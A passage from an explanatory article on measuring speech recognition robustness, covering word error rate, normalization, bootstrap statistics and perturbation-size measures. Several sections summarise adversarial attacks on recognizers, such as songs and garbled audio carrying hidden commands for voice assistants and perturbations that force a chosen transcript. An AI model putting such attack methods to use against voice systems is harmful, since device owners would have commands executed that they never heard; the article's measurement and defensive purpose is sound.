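# Measuring how well speech recognition withstands noise and adversarial attack

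## Speech recognition and three meanings of robustness

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written text. Programs that do this, called recognizers, supply the text for voice assistants, video captions and meeting transcripts. On a clear recording of someone reading aloud, the best recognizers get only a few words in a hundred wrong. Their accuracy falls when the room echoes, when a fan is running, when the speaker's accent was rare in the training data, or when someone has altered the recording to cause errors. The ability to withstand these conditions is usually called robustness, but the word covers at least three properties, and researchers measure each of them differently. Most of the measurements start from the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the output divided by the number of words in the reference transcript,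 the text used as the correct answer in a test set.

### How a recognizer works

A recording reaches the computer as a waveform, a list of numbers that trace air pressure over time. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, divides the processing into four steps. Preprocessing picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. Feature extraction cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, usually about 20 milliseconds long, and computes the strength of each frequency band in each frame, on a scale that roughly imitates human hearing. A neural network then turns these features into probabilities for letters or pieces of words. Decoding turns the probabilities into text.

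Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many later studies test, converts all audio to 16,000 samples a second. It then computes 80 frequency values over a 25-millisecond window, moving the window forward 10 milliseconds at a time (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Thirty seconds of audio, the most Whisper takes in at once, starts as 480,000 samples and becomes 3,000 frames of 80 values.

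Decoding needs a search because choosing the most likely label in each frame does not always produce the most likely text. For example, suppose the network assigns probability 0.4 to the letter "a" and 0.6 to a blank in each of two frames. The most likely single sequence is blank-blank, at 0.36, which produces no text. But three sequences (a-a, a-blank and blank-a) produce the text "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.64. Many recognizers therefore use beam search, which keeps several candidate texts while processing the recording and chooses among them at the end.

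The blank in this example belongs to connectionist temporal classification (CTC), one of three designs that Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, sets out with their formulas. A CTC model adds up the probabilities of every frame-by-frame sequence $q$ that reduces to the text $y$ once repeated labels merge and blanks drop out:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{q \to y} \prod_t P(q_t \mid x)$$

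The product treats each frame's label as independent of the others, given the audio $x$. An encoder-decoder model, such as Whisper, does not assume this. Its encoder converts the whole recording into an internal representation, and its decoder writes one piece of text at a time, each with a probability $P(y_u \mid x, y_{1:u-1})$ that depends on the text so far. A transducer also conditions on the earlier text but uses the audio only up to the present moment, $P(y_u \mid x_{1:t}, y_{1:u-1})$, so it suits live transcription.

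Recognizers can also be classified by where their parts come from. Self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 learn to represent speech from raw audio without transcripts. They have no usable decoder, so developers fine-tune them on transcribed speech to make them produce text. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes speech language models as an audio encoder joined to a large language model by an adapter, a small component that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process.

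These families overlap. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of speech recognizers, listed 74 open models in March 2026. Fifteen used a self-supervised encoder, and fourteen of those had a CTC output. The most common decoder among the 74 was the encoder-decoder transformer, with 32 models, followed by CTC with 26, large language models with 12 and transducers with 8 (hybrids count twice).

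### Three definitions

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, distinguish robustness to data from another source, to random noise and to deliberate attack. In the formulas for these three kinds, $f$ is the recognizer, $(x, y)$ is a recording and its reference transcript, $D$ is the collection of speech from which a tester draws them, and $e(f(x), y)$ is the error of the output, such as its WER.

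Robustness to corruption concerns changes that nobody chose in order to mislead the recognizer, such as traffic noise, echo or compression. The measure is the expected error over a distribution $C$ of such changes:

$$R_{\text{corruption}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,[\,e(f(c(x)),\,y)\,]$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed the matching formula for image classifiers, where $C$ approximates how often each corruption occurs in the world. That condition is demanding because a distribution that fits a kitchen does not fit a railway platform. The same recognizer therefore has a different value of $R_{\text{corruption}}$ for each place it is used.

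For robustness to a change of data, the tester adds nothing to the recordings and takes them from a different source $D'$, with other speakers, microphones, subjects or styles of talk:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,[\,e(f(x),\,y)\,]$$

Radford and colleagues compared a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, with a large Whisper model that had not been trained on it. Both scored a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. On thirteen other test sets, the wav2vec 2.0 model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%, a difference that a buyer could not have predicted from the LibriSpeech result.

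Robustness to attack replaces the average over disturbances by a maximum. A perturbation $\delta$ is a signal added to the recording, and the attacker may use any perturbation whose size stays within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} e(f(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form standard, again for images. The size limit stands in for similarity as people perceive it, and Mądry and colleagues call for better notions of that similarity.

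The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker fits a new perturbation to every recording. Hendrycks and Dietterich define attack robustness with the worst perturbation chosen outside the probability, which, read literally, means one perturbation for all inputs. Tailored perturbations can do at least as much damage as a shared one, so the two definitions can give different figures for the same recognizer. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) include both kinds of attack in *Speech Robust Bench*, a set of 114 test scenarios for recognizers, because they consider a shared perturbation inserted somewhere in the transcription pipeline the more realistic threat.

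### Why a low average does not bound the worst case

Suppose an utterance has exactly 1,000 possible perturbations, all equally likely. The recognizer transcribes every word correctly under 999 of them and gets every word wrong under the other one. The expected WER is 0.1%, which looks excellent, but the maximum is 100%.

Random testing is a poor way to find the bad case. A tester who draws perturbations at random, with replacement, needs 693 draws for a 50% chance of finding it and 2,995 for a 95% chance. The average error does put an upper limit on the maximum. If a perturbation of probability $p$ causes an error $M$, the average is at least $pM$, so $M$ is at most the average divided by $p$. Here that gives 0.1% divided by 0.001, or 100%. The bound loosens as $p$ shrinks, and in real audio $p$ is tiny. Even if each sample in one second of audio can only stay the same or move one step up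 or down, the number of possible perturbations has more than 7,600 digits.

Conversely, if the maximum error within a size limit is small, the average error over noise within that limit is also small. But this does not show how well the system performs in a noisy street, where the disturbance is far larger than the limit allows.

Olivier and Raj found that the largest Whisper model had a WER of 1.6% on clean recordings and 32.6% when white noise was as strong as the speech. An attack raised the WER to 45.3% with a perturbation about 3,000 times weaker in power than the speech. The maximum WER at that perturbation strength may be higher, because the attack searches for harmful perturbations without trying them all.

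*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes a criterion between the average and the maximum. It fixes a tolerance $\rho$ and requires an input to survive at least a share $1-\rho$ of perturbations. The invented utterance, which fails under 1 perturbation in 1,000, passes at a tolerance of 1 in 100 and fails at 1 in 10,000. The looser tolerance may be reasonable for background noise, because traffic noise isn't chosen to cause errors. An attacker can search for the one harmful perturbation, so the 999 harmless ones offer no protection.

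### What the correct output would be

All three formulas compare the output with a correct transcript $y$, and the attack formula assumes that $y$ stays correct after the perturbation. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three rules in the literature for deciding whether the output after a perturbation is an error. It counts as an error if it differs from the output before the perturbation, from the true label of the original input, or from the true label of the altered input, depending on the rule. The rules agree when the original output was correct and the perturbation doesn't change the true label.

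The three meanings of robustness can give different verdicts on the same transcript. Suppose a speaker says "fifteen" and a burst of noise covers the end of the word, so that listeners hear "fifty". A recognizer that still writes "fifteen" is correct if judged by what the speaker said, but wrong if judged by what listeners now hear. Switching to "fifty" reverses both verdicts. A recognizer that writes "sixteen" both before and after the noise passes the test of unchanged output but fails the other two. Diochnos and colleagues prefer to judge the output against the truth about the altered input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) adds that a perturbation within the size limit can change the true label, in which case keeping the same output is a mistake.

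Someone, normally a human listener, therefore has to judge what an altered speech recording contains. Four cases show how much depends on the choice of judge.

**A strong accent** is a change of data, because there is no clean original to compare with. The correct output is the words the speaker said. Someone from the speaker's home town may understand every word when a foreigner misses half, so the sensible standard is a listener who knows the accent. It is harder to separate the effect of accent from other differences between recordings. The wav2vec 2.0 model that scored 2.7% on LibriSpeech scored 35.6% on CORAAL, a corpus of interviews with speakers of African American varieties of English, but those recordings are also spontaneous conversation, so the figure cannot be attributed to accent or dialect alone. Shah and colleagues address this by including only accented recordings with high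 estimated sound quality.

A speech recognizer should leave out indistinct background chatter, but whether it should transcribe a second person speaking clearly depends on what the transcript is for. Suppose the reference transcript is "please close the back door" and the recognizer adds four words that someone else at the table said. Its WER is 4 divided by 5, or 80%, even though it misheard nothing. That penalty is fair for dictation. For the minutes of a meeting, the reference transcript is at fault because it should have included both people's words. Loudness does not determine whose words belong in the transcript, since two people may be equally loud.

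**Music with a hidden command.** *CommanderSong* (2018) reports a listener survey on songs altered so that a recognizer outputs a command. None of the participants could make out any word of the command. Between 15% and 28% of them, depending on the genre, noticed something abnormal in songs meant for direct input to the recognizer. About 65% did in songs meant to be played through a loudspeaker, and many of them blamed the equipment. The correct output for such a song is the lyrics if the task includes singing, and otherwise nothing. An instrumental piece has an empty reference transcript, so calculating WER would require dividing by zero, and a tester has to count false commands some other way.

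In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tried to make spoken commands that recognizers could understand but people could not, by removing features that only people use. Online workers understood the garbled "OK Google" 22% of the time and "turn on airplane mode" 24% of the time. But they understood the garbled "call 911" 94% of the time, slightly more often than the normal recording (87%), so intelligibility evidently has to be checked for each phrase.

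Whether a clip counts as unintelligible also depends on the test. Carlini and colleagues used full knowledge of the recognizer to make a stronger version of the attack, which no listener could transcribe. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) used the same method on familiar phrases but gave listeners easier, two-option tasks, where guessing yields 50%. Listeners told the clips from the same clips played backwards 70.6% of the time, picked the missing last word of a phrase 67.6% of the time, and solved spoken sums 64.6% of the time. These scores are modest but well above chance, so calling such clips "unintelligible" means only that listeners can't transcribe them.

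The correct transcript for such a clip depends on the purpose of the test. If the standard is the original words, "call 911" is a correct transcription of badly damaged speech. If the standard is what a listener hears, the same output is a security failure, because the device acts on words its owner did not hear. The right standard cannot be determined from the audio alone, so a test that doesn't state its purpose has no definite right answer for this clip.

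No single person hears perfectly either. Radford and colleagues cite a human error rate of 5.8% on LibriSpeech's clean test set, compared with 1.4% for the best system at the time. The listener in these definitions is ideal, and reference transcripts only approximate what that listener would write.

### Who needs the measurements

Developers want to know which change in design or training to keep, so they need the error for each kind of disturbance separately. An average over everyday recordings doesn't help them much. Shah and colleagues point out that the volunteer recordings in the Common Voice collection mix cheap microphones, background noise and non-native pronunciation, so the cause of a bad score is unclear. Someone buying a recognizer for a call centre or a hospital wants to know which product makes the fewest errors on that organisation's own callers or patients, so the relevant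 test is usually a change of data. Fairness auditors compare the losses of different groups of speakers. Shah and colleagues found marked gaps between English and Spanish, and between men and women.

Security teams need to know how the recognizer performs in the worst case, and what the attacker knows and can alter. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to filter out hateful speech. The uploader can take time preparing the file and try again after every failure, so the recognizer's average error under café noise is almost no help in deciding whether the platform should rely on the transcript.

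## Word error rate and ways to state a loss of accuracy

To compute a word error rate, a scoring program first aligns two texts, pairing the words of the recognizer's output with those of the reference transcript. A pair of different words is a substitution. A reference word without a partner is a deletion, and an output word without a partner is an insertion. If $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of these errors and $N$ is the number of words in the reference transcript, then

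$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the recognizer outputs "turn of kitchen light". "Off" has become "of", "the" is missing and "lights" has become "light". That makes three errors in five spoken words, a word error rate of 60%.

Pairing the same words strictly from left to right would put "kitchen" opposite "the" and "light" opposite "kitchen", for a total of four errors. The definition therefore uses the alignment with the fewest errors. A program finds it by filling in a table in which $d(i,j)$ is the smallest number of errors between the first $i$ reference words and the first $j$ output words:

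$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

The three options are to delete a word, insert a word, or pair two words, where $c$ is 0 if the paired words are the same and 1 if they differ. The table starts from $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$, and its last cell holds the total number of edits.

The total number of errors is unique, but it can be divided into substitutions, deletions and insertions in more than one way, as von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*. If the reference is "call mum" and the output is "mum now", the two errors can be two substitutions, or a deletion of "call" and an insertion of "now". A claim that one recognizer deletes more words than another may therefore depend partly on the scoring software. In a long meeting, the alignment with the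 fewest errors can pair words that people spoke far apart in time, so von Neumann and colleagues describe versions of word error rate that forbid such pairs.

### Scores above 100% and invented text

WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit. If a recognizer writes 50 wrong words against a five-word reference, five of them are substitutions and 45 are insertions, so the WER is 50 divided by 5, or 1,000%. A recognizer that writes nothing scores 100%. In *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes*, Moore and Li (2026) took five recognizers trained on Lhasa Tibetan and tested them on recordings of the Amdo dialect. Tibetan spelling doesn't consistently mark where words end, so they used a dictionary program to divide the texts into words. On one Amdo collection, all five recognizers had WERs between 101% and 121%, worse than if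 they had written nothing, although their character error rates were only around 50%.

A single very long, wrong output can dominate an average. Suppose a recognizer transcribes 99 of 100 five-word utterances perfectly and outputs 50 wrong words for the other. Its WER over the whole set is 50 divided by 500, or 10%. A recognizer that gets one word wrong in every second utterance has the same WER, although it behaves quite differently.

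Something similar happened when Shah and colleagues tested six recognizers on Spanish speech under seven kinds of disturbance. Nvidia's Canary had the lowest WER on clean Spanish (3.2%) but the worst average loss, 120.3 on a scale that gives less weight to losses where the sound is worse. Its loss on accented speech was 699.9 on that scale. Without that category, Canary's average would have been 23.7, the second best of the six. Before weighting, the loss on accented speech was 205 percentage points. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed 100% of the words spoken, so Canary must have inserted more words than the speakers said.

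Very high WERs usually come from text with no basis in the audio, or from a recognizer repeating a phrase in a loop. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), an evaluation of recognizers on Dutch speech, found both among its 50 worst transcripts, all of which had a WER of 200% or more. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), the best-known study of invented text, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues sent 13,140 short recordings, about 40 hours of interviews, to OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

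To find invented passages, Koenecke and colleagues transcribed the recordings in April and May 2023. They looked for outputs that differed between the two runs and were longer than the reference, then checked these by hand. In one recording the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's output was "take the bread and add butter", followed by "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The WER for that output is 11 errors divided by 6 reference words, or 183%. The output from the other run had a different invented continuation, about egg wash.

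The check confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. The true overall rate is probably higher because the method misses any invention that was identical in both runs. Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained inventions, and 38% of these included something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. By December 2023, after updates to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text.

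This would barely change a corpus-wide WER. The recordings averaged roughly 14 words, so ten invented words in each of the 187 affected recordings would add about one percentage point. Koenecke and colleagues make the same point with the example of "orchestra violence", which a reader can easily recognise as "orchestra violins", whereas an invented sentence gives no such clue.

They also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon and three other companies, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison is weak because they had picked recordings on which Whisper failed. Later tests contradict the conclusion. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%.

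WER is undefined for recordings without speech, so testers measure the share of these recordings for which the recognizer outputs any text. This share depends heavily on the choice of recordings. For Whisper large-v3, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40.3%, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% on their own test set. For recordings that do contain speech, *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), a paper describing a commercial recognizer, counts how many times per hour the recognizer inserts or substitutes several words in a row. This count includes both invented sentences and long stretches of misrecognized speech.

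### Counting characters

The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula with characters in place of words. "Turn off the kitchen lights" has 27 characters including spaces. The output "turn of kitchen light" is missing six of them: an "f", the word "the" with one space, and an "s". The CER is 22%, against a WER of 60%, because CER counts only the wrong characters in a nearly correct word, while WER counts the whole word as an error. Across the recordings in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), the average CER was 5.1% and the average WER 10.2%.

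CER suits languages whose writing does not separate words, such as Chinese, but it can rank recognizers differently from a score based on larger units. Moore and Li fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 model and a small Whisper model on Amdo speech. The wav2vec 2.0 model had the lower CER, 10.5% against 14.4%, but Whisper had the lower error rate on words segmented with a dictionary, 29.5% against 35.3%. Such a difference may arise from how errors are distributed, since ten wrong characters can make ten words wrong if they are spread out but only two if they are close together.

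### Pooling words or averaging utterances

A test set has many utterances, and there are two ways to combine them. With $e_i$ errors and $N_i$ reference words in utterance $i$, out of $n$ utterances, Moore and Li write them as

$$E_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i N_i} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{per utterance}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{N_i}$$

Pooling gives every word equal weight, while averaging the WERs of individual utterances gives every utterance equal weight. Suppose a recognizer gets a one-word reply wrong and makes one mistake in a 99-word answer. The pooled WER is 2 errors divided by 100 words, or 2%. The two utterances have WERs of 100% and about 1%, which average to 50.5%.

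Real test sets show a milder form of this gap because recognizers tend to do worse on short utterances. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) tested a wav2vec 2.0 model on MELD, a collection of television dialogue. Utterances of up to ten words made up 71.5% of the collection and had a WER of 73.3%, compared with 38.8% for the longest ones. An average per utterance would therefore be well above the pooled figure. Pooling is the usual definition, and it suits a buyer who pays people to correct transcripts word by word. If each utterance is a separate command to a device, the average per utterance is closer to what the user experiences. When a paper reports a "mean WER" without specifying the method, readers can't tell which of the two it is.

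### Text normalization

"Twenty-five" and "25" mean the same thing, but a program that compares them word by word counts an error. Before scoring, testers therefore apply text normalization, a set of rules that removes differences of case, punctuation, spelling and number format. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* found an average WER of 21.83% on raw text. Lower-casing the same text and removing its punctuation reduced the average to 11.29%, and a fuller set of rules reduced it to 10.16%. In *Beyond Levenshtein* (2024), three scoring programs gave the same transcripts average WERs of 25.7%, 26.0% and 27.9%.

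Normalizers also introduce errors. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) collects correct outputs that Whisper's English rules turn into errors. For instance, the rules change "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", which produces two errors in three words. Whisper's rules for other languages do not convert numbers.

The way numbers are written can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on Polish parliamentary speeches from the VoxPopuli collection, once normally and once with a prompt that made it spell out numbers. Against a reference with spelled-out numbers, the prompted version had the lower WER, 7.52% against 7.85%. When they converted the numbers in both the output and the reference to digits, the normal version had the lower WER, 6.97% against 7.23%. On a second Polish collection, with more numbers, the conversion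 lowered normal Whisper's WER from 15.34% to 13.32%. The conversion also changes $N$, the number of words in the reference. Spelled out, the year 1984 is one word in German, three in English and six in French, so mishearing the same date can change WER by quite different amounts.

A developer's normalization rules may also favor the developer's own model. Radford and colleagues developed Whisper's normalizer alongside Whisper and compared it with an independent one. The two had similar effects on most test sets, but on three, Whisper's normalizer lowered the WER of Whisper models markedly more than that of other models. Normalization also cannot correct errors in the reference transcripts. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) flagged errors in roughly 3% of VoxPopuli's English reference words.

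How much to normalize depends on who uses the text. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven recognizers for live dictation, where the user has to fix every misplaced capital or comma. For messages read in a quiet room, WERs ranged from 3.9% to 13.6% when capitals and punctuation were ignored, and from 8.8% to 22.8% when both were counted. Someone who only wants to search old recordings for a topic can reasonably use the first range.

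### Four ways to compare a loss

WER degradation is the WER on disturbed speech minus the WER on clean speech. If noise raises recognizer A's WER from 2% to 6% and recognizer B's from 8% to 11%, the degradation is 4 percentage points for A and 3 for B.

| Measure | A | B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER on clean speech | 2% | 8% | A |
| WER in noise | 6% | 11% | A |
| WER degradation | 4 points | 3 points | B |
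| Noisy WER divided by clean WER | 3 | 1.4 | B |

A is the better recognizer to choose because it makes fewer errors in quiet and in noise, and therefore in any mixture of the two. WER in noise measures how many errors a buyer should expect there, and WER degradation measures how many of those errors the noise caused, which is useful to an engineer. If a better microphone removed all the noise, it would prevent four errors per hundred words with A and three with B. Those figures help in deciding whether to buy the microphone, but B's smaller degradation is not a reason to choose it over A.

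The ratio shows by what factor the noise multiplies the errors, but it becomes unstable when the clean WER is close to zero. A recognizer that goes from 0.1% to 0.6% has a ratio of 6, twice A's, but still gets more than 99% of words right. Ratios are handier for comparing two groups of speakers under the same conditions. Shah and colleagues take the logarithm of women's WER divided by men's, so if one group's WER is double the other's, the value has the same size whichever group it is, and only the sign differs.

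Von Neumann and colleagues say that a measure for ranking systems should be "unfoolable", meaning that there is no obvious way to improve the score without improving the system. WER degradation and the ratio both fail this test. If A's developers raised its WER on clean speech from 2% to 5%, with no other change, its degradation would fall from 4 points to 1 and its ratio from 3 to 1.2. Neither figure should be published without the two WERs used to calculate it.

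Subtraction also requires the same words in both conditions. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, Google's Gemini had a WER of 6.9% in a quiet room and 2.5% with a fan running. Subtracting these would give a WER degradation of −4.4 points, an apparent improvement with the fan on. But the speaker read different messages in the two conditions, and Mansoor and colleagues warn against comparing them. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem for simulated noise by adding the noise to the clean recordings. For accented speech and conversations, they subtract the WER on audiobook readings, so their figure also includes differences in vocabulary and speaking style. For attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence, the output must also be compared with the attacker's text.

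### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give another score. The simplest case is a yes-or-no result. If an attack succeeds on 66 of 100 utterances, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{100}} \approx 0.093$$

or about nine percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 75%. Halving the margin would take four times as many utterances.

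This formula doesn't work for WER because word errors come in clusters. A cough can spoil three words, and a runaway output can add fifty errors. Researchers usually use the bootstrap instead. From a test set of 1,000 utterances, a program draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the new set's WER. It repeats this at least a thousand times. The confidence interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results.

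The bootstrap assumes that the drawn units are independent, but utterances by one speaker are not. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, therefore draw whole blocks, such as all the utterances of one speaker in one meeting. They simulated test results a thousand times for two recognizers with known WERs of 10% and 9.5%. With strong correlation inside blocks of 30 utterances, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true difference only 41% of the time, while the block intervals contained it 96% of the time. On real meeting recordings, an improvement of 1.80 points had an interval of 1.67 to 1.94 when they drew utterances, and 1.51 to 2.09 when they drew blocks. Both intervals exclude zero, but with intervals of these widths, an improvement of 0.2 points would have been significant only when drawing utterances.

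To compare two recognizers, testers should score both on the same drawn utterances and compute the difference for each draw. This paired test removes the variation that comes from some utterances being hard for every recognizer, so it can find a difference even when the systems' separate intervals overlap. In the quiet-room test by Mansoor and colleagues, a setting of Gemini that tidies up speech scored 3.9%, with an interval of 3.2% to 4.7%. The nearest competitor scored 5.1%, with an interval of 4.3% to 5.9%. These intervals overlap, but the paired test found a clear difference. Moore and Li also caution that overlapping intervals do not show that two systems are equally good.

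Mansoor and colleagues also found a much larger gap between Zoom's recognizer and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe on whispered messages. The two had nearly the same WER in the quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%, but scored 34.7% and 8.8% on whispers. Zoom is clearly worse, but the size of the difference is uncertain. With only 16 whispered messages, the interval around the 25.8-point difference runs from 10.3 to 51.7. All the messages also came from one speaker, so resampling them can't show how well the recognizers handle other people's whispers. To test that, Mansoor and colleagues used EARS, a collection in which 107 people read the same text normally and in a whisper. Zoom and the three other recognizers that had dropped many whispered words in the first test dropped between 7% and 31% of the whispered words in EARS, while six others dropped under 2%.

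Making many comparisons produces some false alarms. Eleven recognizers make 55 pairs, and if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still show a significant difference in two or three pairs on average. Mansoor and colleagues apply the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### When "not" counts as much as "um"

WER gives every word the same weight. If a patient says "um I did not take the tablets", a recognizer that drops "um" and one that drops "not" both have a WER of 1 in 7. The first transcript is arguably an improvement, but the second could lead to a wrong dose.

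One response is to decide in advance which words matter. Mansoor and colleagues score dictation against both the script the speaker meant to send and a record of what the speaker said, which differ by 4.2% of the words. Leaving out an "um" does not count as an error against the script. Other testers give extra weight to names and other important words, as *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) describes in its survey of such measures. Someone has to choose the weights, though, and a hospital and a film archive would choose different ones.

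Other metrics compare the meanings of the reference and the output. SemDist uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures the angle between the two lists. BERTScore does something similar word by word. To test whether people agree with these scores, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (*Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, 2026) showed 119 volunteers a reference with two outputs and asked which output was better. They kept only the cases in which the judges were unanimous, about 48% of the total. The output with the lower WER was the one the judges preferred in 75.5% of these cases, and the output with the lower CER was in 86.3%. The best version of SemDist matched the judges more often than CER did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

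CER's strong result is surprising because CER doesn't measure meaning. It may have done well partly because two outputs for a short sentence often have the same number of wrong words, and so the same WER, but different numbers of wrong characters. The sentences came from audiobooks, so the result may not apply to conversation.

The meaning-based scores varied with the language model, the layer that supplied the numbers, and the way of combining them. Von Neumann and colleagues note that such scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same model. The scores are also hard to interpret, since a distance of 0.08 does not correspond to any particular number of mistakes. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting such distances into an equivalent number of edits.

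A more direct method is to have a language model judge each transcript. *mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of commercial recognizers, reports the share of utterances with an error that changes the meaning. An utterance passes if "hi" is transcribed as "hey", but should fail if a "not" is dropped. This measure counts an utterance with one serious error the same as an utterance with ten, and long utterances have more chances to fail. The score also depends on the judging model, so a new version of that model could change the score of an unchanged transcript. For a hospital, a separate count of lost negations, drug names and doses may be more useful than any of these averages, because a person can check each case against the recording.

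## Measuring the size of a disturbance

A robustness result needs to include the strength of the disturbance as well as the loss of accuracy. Few people would blame a recognizer whose WER rose from 2% to 30% while a pneumatic drill was running beside the microphone, but the same rise on a recording that sounds untouched is alarming.

The usual figure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the strength of the speech $x$ with that of the perturbation $\delta$. The strength of each is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared samples:

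$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the speech and the perturbation are equally strong. At 20 dB the speech has 10 times the amplitude of the perturbation, and at 40 dB it has 100 times. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the power ratios are 1, 100 and 10,000. The attack on Whisper used a perturbation about 3,000 times weaker in power than the speech, so its SNR was about 35 dB.

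Testers can also rearrange the SNR formula to limit the size of a perturbation. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) allow any perturbation whose L2 norm is at most $\|x\|_2 \cdot 10^{-s/20}$, where $s$ is the target SNR.

### Energy limits and peak limits

An L2 limit restricts the total energy of a perturbation. An L-infinity limit restricts its largest sample, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i|\delta_i|$, so that no point of the waveform moves by more than a fixed amount. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, built perturbations that made a recognizer output any sentence they chose, and measured their peaks in decibels relative to the peak of the speech:

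$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i| \;-\; 20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

The result is normally negative, and a lower number means a quieter perturbation, the opposite of SNR. Their perturbations averaged −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. They compare this average to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Their printed formula omits the absolute value bars needed to avoid taking logarithms of negative samples. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) restates the measure with the bars.

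Energy and peak can give very different impressions of the same perturbation. Take one second of speech, 16,000 samples, with a peak of 10,000 and a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1,000. Its L2 norm is about 126,500. Now add a steady hiss in which every sample is either +10 or −10. The norm of the hiss is 10 times the square root of 16,000, or about 1,265. A click consisting of a single sample of 1,265 has the same norm, so both disturbances have an SNR of 40 dB. On the peak measure, however, the hiss is at −60 dB and the click at −18 dB, a gap of 42 dB. (The samples of a natural hiss vary in size, and the largest in a second is about four times the typical one, so the gap would be nearer 30 dB.)

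A peak of −32 dB therefore does not correspond to any fixed SNR, including 32 dB. The two limits also permit different sounds. An L-infinity limit just high enough to allow the click would allow a hiss with an amplitude of 1,265 at every sample, which is stronger than the speech.

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a paper on vocal masks that shares Carlini and Wagner's main title, instead uses decibels to compare the intensity of the whole altered recording with that of the original. If a perturbation is uncorrelated with the speech and 20 dB weaker than it, the altered recording has 1.01 times the energy of the original, a difference of 0.04 dB on this scale.

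Misprints cause trouble too. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, print the SNR as

$$\log_{10}\!\left(20\,\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

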